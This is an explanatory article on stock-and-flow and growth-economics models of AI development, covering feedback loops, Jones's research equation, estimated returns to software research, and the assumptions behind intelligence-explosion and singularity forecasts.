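# Stock-and-flow models of AI development: strategic uses and limits as forecasts

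## What is a stock-and-flow model, and what does it mean to run one?

A stock-and-flow model is a set of equations for how a few quantities build up or run down over time. Researchers have built such models of factories, cities and epidemics, and in recent years of AI development. The modeller picks the quantities that seem to matter most, such as the computing power in data centres or the efficiency of training methods, and writes an equation for how each one affects the growth of the others. Running the model means having a computer calculate how these quantities change over time. Some modellers want a date for a milestone, such as the year in which AI can do all of a company's programming. Others want to compare strategies for a company or a state, or to see how the parts of the problem affect one another.

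The people who build these models come from two traditions. One is system dynamics, which grew out of engineering and management research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s. The other is made up of growth economists and AI forecasters, who reached much the same mathematics through theories of how research raises output.

### Stocks, flows and loops

A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, such as installed compute (the computing power a company or country already has) or software efficiency (how much AI capability algorithms get from each unit of compute). A *flow* is the rate at which a stock rises or falls. Chips arriving at a data centre are a flow, and so are chips wearing out. Ford (2019), in *A system dynamics glossary*, describes stocks as "the memory of a system" and adds that only flows can change them. So a government that wants fewer AI chips in a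 rival country cannot set that number directly. It can slow deliveries, but then it has to wait for the old chips to wear out.

A *feedback loop* is a chain of causes that returns to its start. If better AI helps researchers build still better AI, the loop is *reinforcing*, meaning that it amplifies a change. A *balancing* loop counteracts a change. For example, as researchers make progress, they use up the easy ideas, so each further improvement is harder and progress slows. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (Naugle, Langarudi and Clancy, 2023) points out that every loop must contain at least one stock. A stock takes time to change, and without one, a change in any variable would travel round the loop and instantly alter that same variable.

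A *delay* separates a cause from its effect, as when a company orders chips today and gets them next year. According to IEEE's *System Dynamics*, delays often cause a system to oscillate. A company that is short of chips may keep ordering because its earlier orders have not arrived, and end up with too many.

An *exogenous input* is a quantity that the modeller feeds in from outside the model and does not try to explain, such as a forecast of spending on chips. A *parameter* is a constant in one of the equations, such as the percentage of chips that wear out each year. *Structural assumptions* are the modeller's choices about which variables to include, how to link them and what form the equations take. These choices can matter more than any input or parameter value.

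### Where the method came from

Jay Forrester was an electrical engineer who worked on control systems for radar and gun mounts during the Second World War and then on early digital computers. In 1956 he joined MIT's new management school. Forrester recalls in *The beginning of system dynamics* that his first problem came from people at General Electric, who could not understand why their household appliance plants sometimes worked three or four shifts and a few years later had to lay off half their staff. He was not entirely convinced by the obvious explanation, the business cycle.

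So he asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, and wrote columns for inventories, employees and orders on a notebook page. From one week's figures and the company's rules, he could work out how many people it would hire the next week. He then applied the same rules to the new figures. He found that employment could swing up and down even if customers' orders never changed. Lane and Sterman (2019) explain in *Jay W. Forrester* that managers at each link of the supply chain responded sensibly to the information they had, but their decisions combined to produce costly swings.

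Forrester set out the method in *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961. He later applied it to cities and then to the world's population, industry and resources. This work led to World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*.

### Running a model by hand

Running a model means starting from the present values of the stocks, computing the flows, updating the stocks and repeating, as Forrester did with his pencil. Naugle and colleagues write that such models "simulate the logical consequences of known assumptions". A run shows what the modeller's assumptions together imply, which is often hard to see by looking at them, but it adds no new facts about the world.

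Suppose a company has a stock of research knowledge of 100 units. Its researchers add 10 units a year. AI tools add a further amount equal to a fixed percentage of the stock, because the tools get better as the knowledge grows. If K is the stock and g the percentage, then

K(next year) = K(this year) + 10 + g × K(this year).

The 10 units from people are an exogenous input, because nothing in the model affects them, and g is a parameter. With g at 5 percent, the AI tools add 5 units in the first year and the stock reaches 115. In the second year they add 5 percent of 115, or 5.75, and the stock reaches 130.75.

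| End of year | No AI help | 5 percent | 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 130.8 | 142 |
| 3 | 130 | 147.3 | 166.2 |
| 4 | 140 | 164.7 | 192.8 |
| 5 | 150 | 182.9 | 222.1 |

After five years, the stock is 150 with no help from AI tools, about 183 with 5 percent help and about 222 with 10 percent. Doubling the percentage more than doubles the tools' contribution, from about 33 units to 72, because help in the early years makes the later help larger.

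The reinforcing loop in the 10 percent column raises the yearly gain from 20 units to 29, but the growth *rate* falls from 20 percent in the first year to about 15 percent in the fifth, and it would approach 10 percent if the run continued. The loop speeds the company up without producing *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning a growth rate that keeps rising while all exogenous inputs stay fixed. That would require the AI contribution to grow more than in proportion to the stock. Much of the argument about AI that speeds up AI research is about whether the AI contribution grows that fast.

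Changing a model's structure can affect the result as much as changing its numbers. Suppose the help stays at 10 percent, but 15 percent of the knowledge goes out of date every year. This adds a balancing loop, and the stock reaches only about 123 after five years. It can never pass 200, where yearly losses equal yearly gains. Now suppose instead that there are no losses, but the tools in any year reflect the stock two years earlier. If the stock was 100 until the run began, this delay means it ends at 206 instead of 222.

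### Steps and continuous time

The equation above is a *difference equation*: it updates the stock in jumps, here once a year. A *differential equation* gives the rate of change at every instant instead. For the same company it reads

dK/dt = 10 + gK,

where dK/dt is the speed at which K is rising at that moment. Ordinary calculus gives the solution K(t) = (100 + 10/g)e^(gt) − 10/g. After five years this comes to about 185 with 5 percent help and about 230 with 10 percent, a little above the table in both cases. In the continuous version, knowledge gained in January already improves the tools in February. The yearly version makes it wait until the next January.

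Most models have too many interlocking equations for an exact solution of this kind. System dynamicists therefore think of time as continuous but have the computer move in small steps. Ford calls the resulting inaccuracy integration error. Shorter steps reduce it. In the 10 percent case, quarterly steps give 227.7 and monthly steps give 229.1, compared with an exact answer of 229.7.

The step length makes little difference when growth is slow, but a large one when growth is fast. At 50 percent help, yearly steps put the stock at 891 after five years, while the continuous equation puts it at 1,442. Which figure is right depends partly on how the company operates. If it replaces its tools only once a year, yearly steps describe it better.

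### The economists' version

Growth economists write the same kind of equation under other names. *GATE* (2025), for example, describes a model that Epoch AI, a research institute, built to simulate how AI automation might change the world economy. The model's central quantity is *effective compute*, physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a system to a given standard, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute. In one equation, the size of the largest training run rises at exactly the rate at which the economy devotes effective compute to training. Economists would call this a state variable and its law of motion, while system dynamicists would call it a stock with an inflow. Epoch AI adapted its equations for hardware and software efficiency from ones that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to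 explain economic growth through research.

The traditions differ partly in how they approach *calibration*, the setting of parameter values to match an actual case. Economists expect a modeller to take those values from measured data where possible, and users of *GATE* can choose ready-made sets of values taken from published estimates. System dynamicists calibrate too, but they put more weight on whether the loops are right. Naugle and colleagues, who are system dynamicists themselves, think the field has not done enough to test that, and they mention a validation approach in which experts judge whether the equations look plausible. The difference is one of degree, though. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model that descends partly from the economists' work, but AI Futures (2025) describes only some of its parameter values as grounded in data and the rest as "intuitive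 guesses".

A deeper difference is who makes the decisions. Forrester's managers follow fixed rules and use only the information at hand. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses how much the economy saves and invests each year to maximize the total value of consumption, with later consumption counting for less. In the model's basic version, the planner knows exactly how the economy will develop. In the knowledge example, the company would similarly choose its research budget each year knowing exactly what the AI tools will later add.

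Nobody can run such a model with Forrester's notebook method, because this year's investment depends on payoffs that the run has not reached yet. The computer has to search over whole paths instead. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that the model has over forty parameters and is solved with a "clunky variant of gradient descent", a procedure that keeps adjusting a trial answer in whichever direction improves it. The planner also makes the model less realistic. *GATE* lists among its limitations that it leaves out competition between AI companies, which might push them to invest faster or release systems sooner than any planner would. Not all AI models use optimisation, and the AI Futures Project's model has no planner.

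### What people use the models for

The most ambitious use is *predicting a date*. AI Futures built its model to predict when AI will reach milestones such as the automated coder, a system that can replace a project's whole coding staff. Since the forecasters are unsure of many parameters, they use *Monte Carlo simulation*: they run the model many times with randomly drawn parameter values and look at the spread of dates. In the knowledge example, if the AI help were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 percent, half the runs would end above 183 and all of them between 150 and 222. None would reproduce the version in which knowledge goes out of date, which ended at 123, because the draws change the parameter values but not the equation. The forecasters seem well aware of this limitation. One of them, Eli Lifland, moved his median date from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to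 allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out.

A *conditional projection* describes what would follow if certain conditions held, without claiming that they will. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) question whether compute can keep growing at its current pace through 2030, and examine how a slowdown would affect AI's *time horizon*. This measure, tracked by the AI testing organisation METR, is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, often 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. In their theoretical model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. This result can be sound even if compute never slows down, because it only describes how growth in the time horizon depends on growth in compute.

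In practice, people use the same model for both experiments and forecasts, and once it produces a year, they will quote it. Epoch AI tells users not to read the output of its economic model, GATE, as Epoch's own forecast, and the *GATE* paper suggests experiments such as capping the size of training runs or taxing hardware. Yet AI Futures, surveying earlier work, reports that with median parameters the model "predicts AGI in 2034" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task humans can).

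The remaining use is *exposing causal structure*, which may not require numbers. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) diagrams how a country's control over its own AI affects its national power and its rivals' choices. It suggests that an arms race might follow once decision-makers start to focus on how their AI power compares with an adversary's. Forrester's result about General Electric was also of this type, even though he used figures to reach it, because the important finding was that the swings came from inside the company.

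A diagram alone doesn't determine how a stock will behave, because that also depends on the rates. In the knowledge example with both loops (help from AI and knowledge going out of date), the stock levels off at 200 with 10 percent help and 15 percent loss. With the percentages swapped, the same diagram describes a stock that grows without limit.

Models that produce numbers can at least be tested by *back-casting*, which means starting a model at some earlier year, running it up to the present and checking whether it reproduces what happened. A model that fails has something wrong with it, but a wrong model can also pass. Suppose the company's knowledge grew from 100 to 183 over the last five years. The equation with 5 percent AI help fits that growth. So does one with 10 percent help and 5 percent of knowledge going out of date, because only the difference between the two percentages affects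 the path. A record of the stock alone therefore can't show which equation is right. If the company then loses its AI tools, it still gains 10 units the following year under the first equation, but less than one under the second.

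## How is AI that speeds up AI research written as equations?

In the knowledge example, the AI tools made the company faster, but its growth rate still fell. By contrast, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that AI could lead to explosive progress. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that this argument implicitly requires the process to repeat, with each system building the next.

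Good did not specify how much better each machine would be than the last. Suppose the first has a capability of 1 and designs one with 1.5, which designs one with 1.75, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good imagined, but capability never reaches 2. Whether there is an explosion depends on how large the gains are and how fast they come, and a modeller has to specify both to write an equation.

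According to Ord, the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff (1985) and Hans Moravec (1999 and 2003) wrote early equations of this kind. They modelled AI workers who speed up Moore's law, the trend by which computer chips doubled in power about every two years. In a simplified version, chip performance A grows exponentially with a fixed team of human engineers: dA/dt = kA. If the engineers are programs running on the chips, doubling A also doubles their working speed, so dA/dt = kA × A = kA². The growth rate, now kA, rises with A. If A starts at 1 and k is 0.35 a year, which would give the human team its two-year doubling, then A reaches infinity in just under three years.

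That version assumes that chips never get harder to improve. Economists who study research have good reasons to think that most technologies do.

### Jones's equation for ideas

Most current models, like *GATE*, start from Jones's 1995 work. His central equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the stock of ideas or the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The model's behavior depends mostly on the other two constants.

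The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Two teams may make the same discovery, or get in each other's way, so twice as many researchers usually produce less than twice as much. With λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by about 1.6. In Jones's equation, λ is normally 1 or less.

The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises if β is above zero. With β = 0.5, the same team achieves half its original growth rate once the technology is four times as good. The growth rate stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing. In that steady state, A grows λ/β times as fast as L.

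Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report in *Estimating Idea Production* that research inputs in the United States grew by 5.15 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity grew by 1.41 percent. That suggests a λ/β of about 0.27. With human researchers, the equation doesn't produce explosive growth, because better technology doesn't by itself create more researchers, at least not quickly. If their number stays fixed, progress slows.

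### Replacing the researchers with AI

AI changes this because better software can increase the number of researchers. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. If it finds a way to run each of them with half the computation, the same chips can run 2,000. Let A now stand for software efficiency and C for the compute devoted to research. If AI does all the research, then

L = C × A.

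Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (C × A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If compute stays fixed, δ C^λ is a constant, which we can call k. The whole model then reduces to

dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β.

The power p is the *feedback exponent*. Growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1. The λ term reflects that better software enlarges the research workforce, and the β term that the remaining improvements are harder to find. If λ is larger than β, p is above 1 and the growth rate rises even without extra chips or people.

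The step L = C × A treats all software progress as a way of running more copies of the same researcher. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks of it as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. Chan, Winter and colleagues try to include that possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026). The group, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, derives the same exponent and then considers progress that yields more capable systems instead of more copies. To get the same equation, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Nobody seems to have a good way of measuring how many mediocre researchers one brilliant researcher is worth.

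### What the exponent does to growth

Small differences in p have large effects, although they take time to show. Set k to 1 a year and start A at 1. For any p other than 1, the solution is

A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1−p)),

and for p = 1 it is the ordinary exponential, e^t.

| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
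| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the three paths are so close together that an error of about 20 percent in measuring A would make them hard to tell apart. After four years the largest value of A is 165 times the smallest. With p = 0.8, the growth rate falls from 100 percent a year to 56 percent by year four, yet software still becomes 19 times as efficient. Progress can therefore be very fast for a while even with an exponent below 1.

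With p = 1.2, A becomes infinite at year five. When a quantity in a model becomes infinite on a definite date, this is called a *finite-time singularity*. With k = 1 and A starting at 1, it happens after 1/(p − 1) years, so p = 1.1 would put it at year ten. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. Modellers typically think that some limit will take over before then, and that the equation might still describe the years before that limit fairly well. A real singularity would also require the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes, to shrink towards zero.

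*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, explains where the threshold comes from with an example that needs no calculus. In it, each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, so a single AI researcher needs two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers.

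Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the previous one. The second doubling needs 6 papers, which two AI researchers write in three months. The third needs 18 papers, which four of them write in four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the previous one, the second needs 3 papers and takes a month and a half, and the third takes a little over a month. The times for all the doublings then add up to eight months, when the model reaches a singularity. If researchers don't duplicate any work, these cases correspond to exponents of about 0.4 and 1.4.

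### Two different numbers called r

The letter r has different meanings in these papers. Ord uses it for the exponent, which is written as p here. Erdil and colleagues, Eth and Davidson, and Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, often calling it "returns to research effort". Eth and Davidson describe it as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

The ratio and the exponent are easy to confuse because both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5, but the exponent is 1.1. With k = 1, that moves the singularity from year five to year ten. The ratio is enough to tell whether progress would accelerate, but how fast it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ and β.

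### Estimates of the returns to software research

Several groups have tried to estimate from past human research whether the ratio is above 1. Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI studied five kinds of software.

| Field | λ/β, central estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
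| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals. (Linear programming finds the best option under a set of linear constraints, reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true.)

The chess estimate has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the playing strength of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, between 2013 and 2024. They converted gains in strength into equivalent gains in computing speed and used the number of test runs per day as the research input. Chess is also the only one of the five fields with a central estimate below 1.

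The other four estimates each come from a single data point. For computer vision, the data point is an earlier finding that efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Erdil and colleagues used the number of people publishing on the subject as the input, started from a very wide range of possible ratios and narrowed it with Bayesian statistics. The intervals hold only if Jones's equation is right for the field and author counts are a fair measure of research, and a single data point isn't enough to test either assumption.

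A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input, without statistical estimation. This works if both have been growing steadily for long enough. For Stockfish, efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the shortcut gives 2.4. This is almost three times the estimate from the full data, which is below 1.

Eth and Davidson conclude from this evidence that the ratio is probably above 1 for AI. They give most weight to computer vision, which they consider closer to cutting-edge AI than the other four fields, and mention a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI that found a value at least as high for language models. They also note that the vision figure measures how efficiently developers can train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can operate one.

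Their report takes its figures from the Epoch AI estimates, so it is not independent support for them. The same is true of Forethought's follow-up model. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) write that both papers draw heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 estimates.

Chan and colleagues add newer figures, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, although two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1. To work out how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all the research, Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and hence an exponent of 1.39. Each doubling of software efficiency would then take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months,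 roughly today's pace on one recent estimate, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles their output, which is the opposite of the duplication that λ was meant to represent. The value may be an artefact of the data. When research inputs and software efficiency both grow steadily, as they have in AI, the data mostly show the ratio of λ to β and little about either one separately. If we keep the ratio at 1.39 but set λ to 1, the exponent falls to 1.28 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If we set λ to 1 and leave β at 1.01, the exponent is 0.99 and there is no acceleration. The first adjustment seems more consistent with the data, but the result clearly depends on more than the ratio of λ to β.

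Chan and colleagues discuss several biases in the estimates. The compute used for AI grew quickly over the years that the estimates cover, so some progress credited to software may have come from more chips, which would make the ratio too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the ratio too low. Counting authors could bias the ratio in either direction, depending on which neighbouring fields the count includes.

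### Adding up the loops

All of this assumes that AI already does the whole job. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the feedback is strong enough today, while people still do much of the work. Its method uses only *elasticities*, not a complete equation for how humans and AI combine. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay the same. Jones's λ is an example, since 1 percent more researchers produce λ percent more new ideas.

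Cunningham and colleagues draw the model as a diagram and attach an elasticity to each arrow. They follow every route from software efficiency back to the flow of new software improvements, multiply the elasticities along each route, and add the products. If the total is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining. The threshold is 1 because when software is 1 percent more efficient, the yearly improvement must also be 1 percent larger to keep the growth rate the same.

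The basic model has two loops. In the first, the current level of software directly affects the flow of improvements, because the next ones may be easier or harder to find than the last. In the second, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps improve the software. Suppose a 1 percent gain in software efficiency directly raises the flow of improvements by 0.3 percent. It also raises capability by 2 percent, and each percent of capability raises the flow by another 0.3 percent. The second loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the two loops total 0.9. Because the total is below 1, growth slows. If each percent of capability raised the flow by 0.4 percent instead, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up.

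The feedback exponent p equals this total when AI does all the research on fixed compute. In that case, the direct loop has strength 1 − β and the loop through AI labour has strength λ. But Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that elasticities stay constant, so their test applies only to a particular moment. AI could pass it for a year and then fail it, for example after using up the improvements it is good at finding.

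Simple addition works only while the model has a single stock. If better AI also earns money that pays for more chips, compute becomes a second stock, and the modeller needs a table of how strongly each stock affects its own growth and the other's. Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of these effects, is above 1. Suppose software and compute each affect their own growth with a strength of 0.7 and the other's with a strength of 0.4. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they do, because the largest eigenvalue is 1.1.

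### Fifteen percent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues apply the single-stock version to current AI. They rearrange the condition so that the product of three numbers must exceed 1: the return to research (λ/β), how much capability rises with software efficiency, and how much research effort rises with capability. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests into one score.

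They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency is estimated to triple every year, and the staff of leading AI companies and the compute available for experiments have each grown about threefold a year too. To estimate the effect of software on capability, they look at how ECI scores rise with training compute and assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5.

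One extra ECI point therefore takes roughly 15 percent more software efficiency (1 divided by 6.5). With a return of 1, a 15 percent gain in efficiency makes further improvement so much harder that research effort has to rise by 15 percent to keep up the pace. So growth accelerates if an AI that scores one point higher makes research more than 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15 percent.

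Cunningham and colleagues write that they have "almost no evidence" on the actual figure. Their rough estimate of 9 percent starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, though in a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

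The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. People are not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean about 4 percent per point. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by as much, since experiments need compute as well as labour. Each of these corrections puts the true figure further below the threshold.

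Averaging over 16 points works in the other direction, because it hides any recent rise. If productivity rose from twice to four times its original level over the last four points alone, it grew 19 percent per point in that stretch. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, and Chan and colleagues, who cite their work, judge that newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold".

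The threshold is also uncertain, although it looks more solid than the 9 percent estimate. The return of 1 comes from dividing one growth rate by another, the same shortcut that gave a wrong answer for Stockfish. The return also depends on which estimate of software progress is used. Cunningham and colleagues list a more recent one, by Anson Ho, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year once all parts of the training process are counted. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9. But research inputs may also have grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their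 research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and suggest a randomised trial to measure how much each gain in capability adds to researchers' productivity.

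## What do the equations assume before any data are used?

Better data from AI companies would narrow the estimates of λ and β, but a modeller must first choose the equation in which these constants appear. Most modellers in this field let growth follow a power law, treat progress as continuous and describe AI capability with a single number. They also have to decide how well one input can replace another, and which quantities to hold constant or feed in from outside the model.

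### The power law

Under the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth is exponential when p = 1 and leads to a singularity at any p above 1, with no case in between. Ord shows that this gap comes from the power law itself, and that other equations allow growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity.

He replaces A^p with an unspecified function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). Growth is faster than exponential if the growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually rises above every fixed level. A singularity requires more than that. Since A climbs at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the whole climb to infinity takes

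∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value of A to infinity.

A singularity occurs only if this integral is finite. Every power of A with an exponent above 1 gives both faster-than-exponential growth and a finite integral. The function A log A also gives faster-than-exponential growth, because its growth rate, log A (the natural logarithm), rises without limit, but its integral is infinite. The table compares A log A with the exponent of 1.2 used earlier, with k = 1 and A starting at 2.72, where log A is 1.

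| Year | dA/dt = A^1.2 | dA/dt = A log A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 11 | 15 |
| 2 | 78 | 1,618 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 530 million |
| 4 | 430 million | 5 × 10^23 |
| 5 | infinite | 3 × 10^64 |

After four years the A log A path is ahead by a factor of about 10^15, but about five weeks later the power-law path reaches infinity, which the A log A path never does. So we can infer very little from a singularity in the equation about which path is faster in the years before it.

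Ord gives one way A log A could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, each researcher's productivity could grow in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another's work. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist known for predicting a "singularity", preferred this form in 2003 because he found infinite knowledge in a finite world hard to explain. Ord concedes that the range of functions between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth outside it. But the possibility of such growth still affects how people should read data. If a measure of AI progress grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, a modeller who had assumed a power law would infer a singularity, but none would ever occur if the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month.

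The power law also assumes that A has no ceiling. Each doubling of A lowers a fixed team's growth rate by the same proportion, whether software is ten times or a trillion times as efficient as today, so progress never stops. Ord calls this a by-product of the equation's form. Subtracting a term that starts small and grows faster than the rest adds a ceiling. In dA/dt = kA − kA²/M, for example, A levels off at M. Some real ceilings are easy to see, as in Cunningham and colleagues' example of low-level code that runs at 50 percent of its possible efficiency and can improve by at most a factor of two.

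### Continuous time

In a differential equation, every improvement starts contributing to the next one immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help build a successor. Ord argues that if this generation time is fixed, there can be no singularity, however large the improvements are.

Take dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1. In continuous time, A is infinite after one year. Now suppose that each generation takes a year to build and adds the square of the current level:

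A(next generation) = A + A².

A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. It is still finite on every date, because only a finite number of generations come before that date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of a differential equation with a fixed delay, like the two-year delay in the knowledge example.

A singularity becomes possible if the generation time shrinks. If the first generation takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years. A would then reach infinity even if each generation added only 1. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that A grows without limit. If the generations instead take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies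 A by 2^A.

Solomonoff's model of AI workers that speed up Moore's law meets both conditions, because each doubling of computing speed halves the time the next one takes.

Forecasters often track the *doubling time* of AI progress, which is different from the generation time. In the A + A² example, the fifth generation multiplies A by 1,807. That is almost eleven doublings in a year, so the doubling time has fallen to about a month while the generation time is still a year.

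Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but better training methods take months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest improvement loops involve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements soon. If the generation time falls to some minimum and each generation improves on the last by a constant proportion, growth speeds up for a while, settles into a faster exponential, and eventually levels off.

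The argument seems convincing against a literal singularity, although hardly anyone was predicting one. It gives less reason to doubt that progress could be very fast. Ord notes that even speeding up the human pace of research tenfold would fit a decade of progress into each year. The argument matters most for dates taken from the steep end of a continuous model's curve, where the equation can fit many generations of AI into a few weeks.

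### One number for capability

The step L = C × A in the standard derivation treats doubling software efficiency as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. If research ability were a single number that adds up across people, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

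Tadepalli's model separates *capability* from *efficiency*. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all (the automation fraction, f, in other models). Efficiency is how much research output AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. With compute and human staff fixed, self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines the pace.

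If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for its share of the work, but people still do the rest at their old speed, which limits overall progress. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks. Its research labour can then never exceed its human staff plus the AI workers its chips can already run, and a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress as ideas get harder to find.

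Tadepalli estimates separate returns to research for efficiency and capability, both of which must be above 1. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both are above 1 in 49 percent of the Monte Carlo runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability and puts more trust in the result that efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of the runs.

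Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is based on task length, and further assumes that each doubling of it automates the same fraction of the remaining human work, about 60 percent. The model only partly solves the problem of weak researchers, because within a single task it still treats doing the work better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply. Tadepalli acknowledges this but considers it easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

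Cunningham and colleagues divide capability differently, into *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, and *broad* capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for accelerating software progress, so AI's skill at AI research could accelerate while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across all capabilities, because AI is improving fastest at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. A narrow system might also discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. But a modeller who uses one number for capability has assumed that AI research and the rest of the economy benefit together.

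Even for a single skill, whether progress is faster than exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Researchers usually measure chess programs with Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength. As Ord points out, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale usually doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

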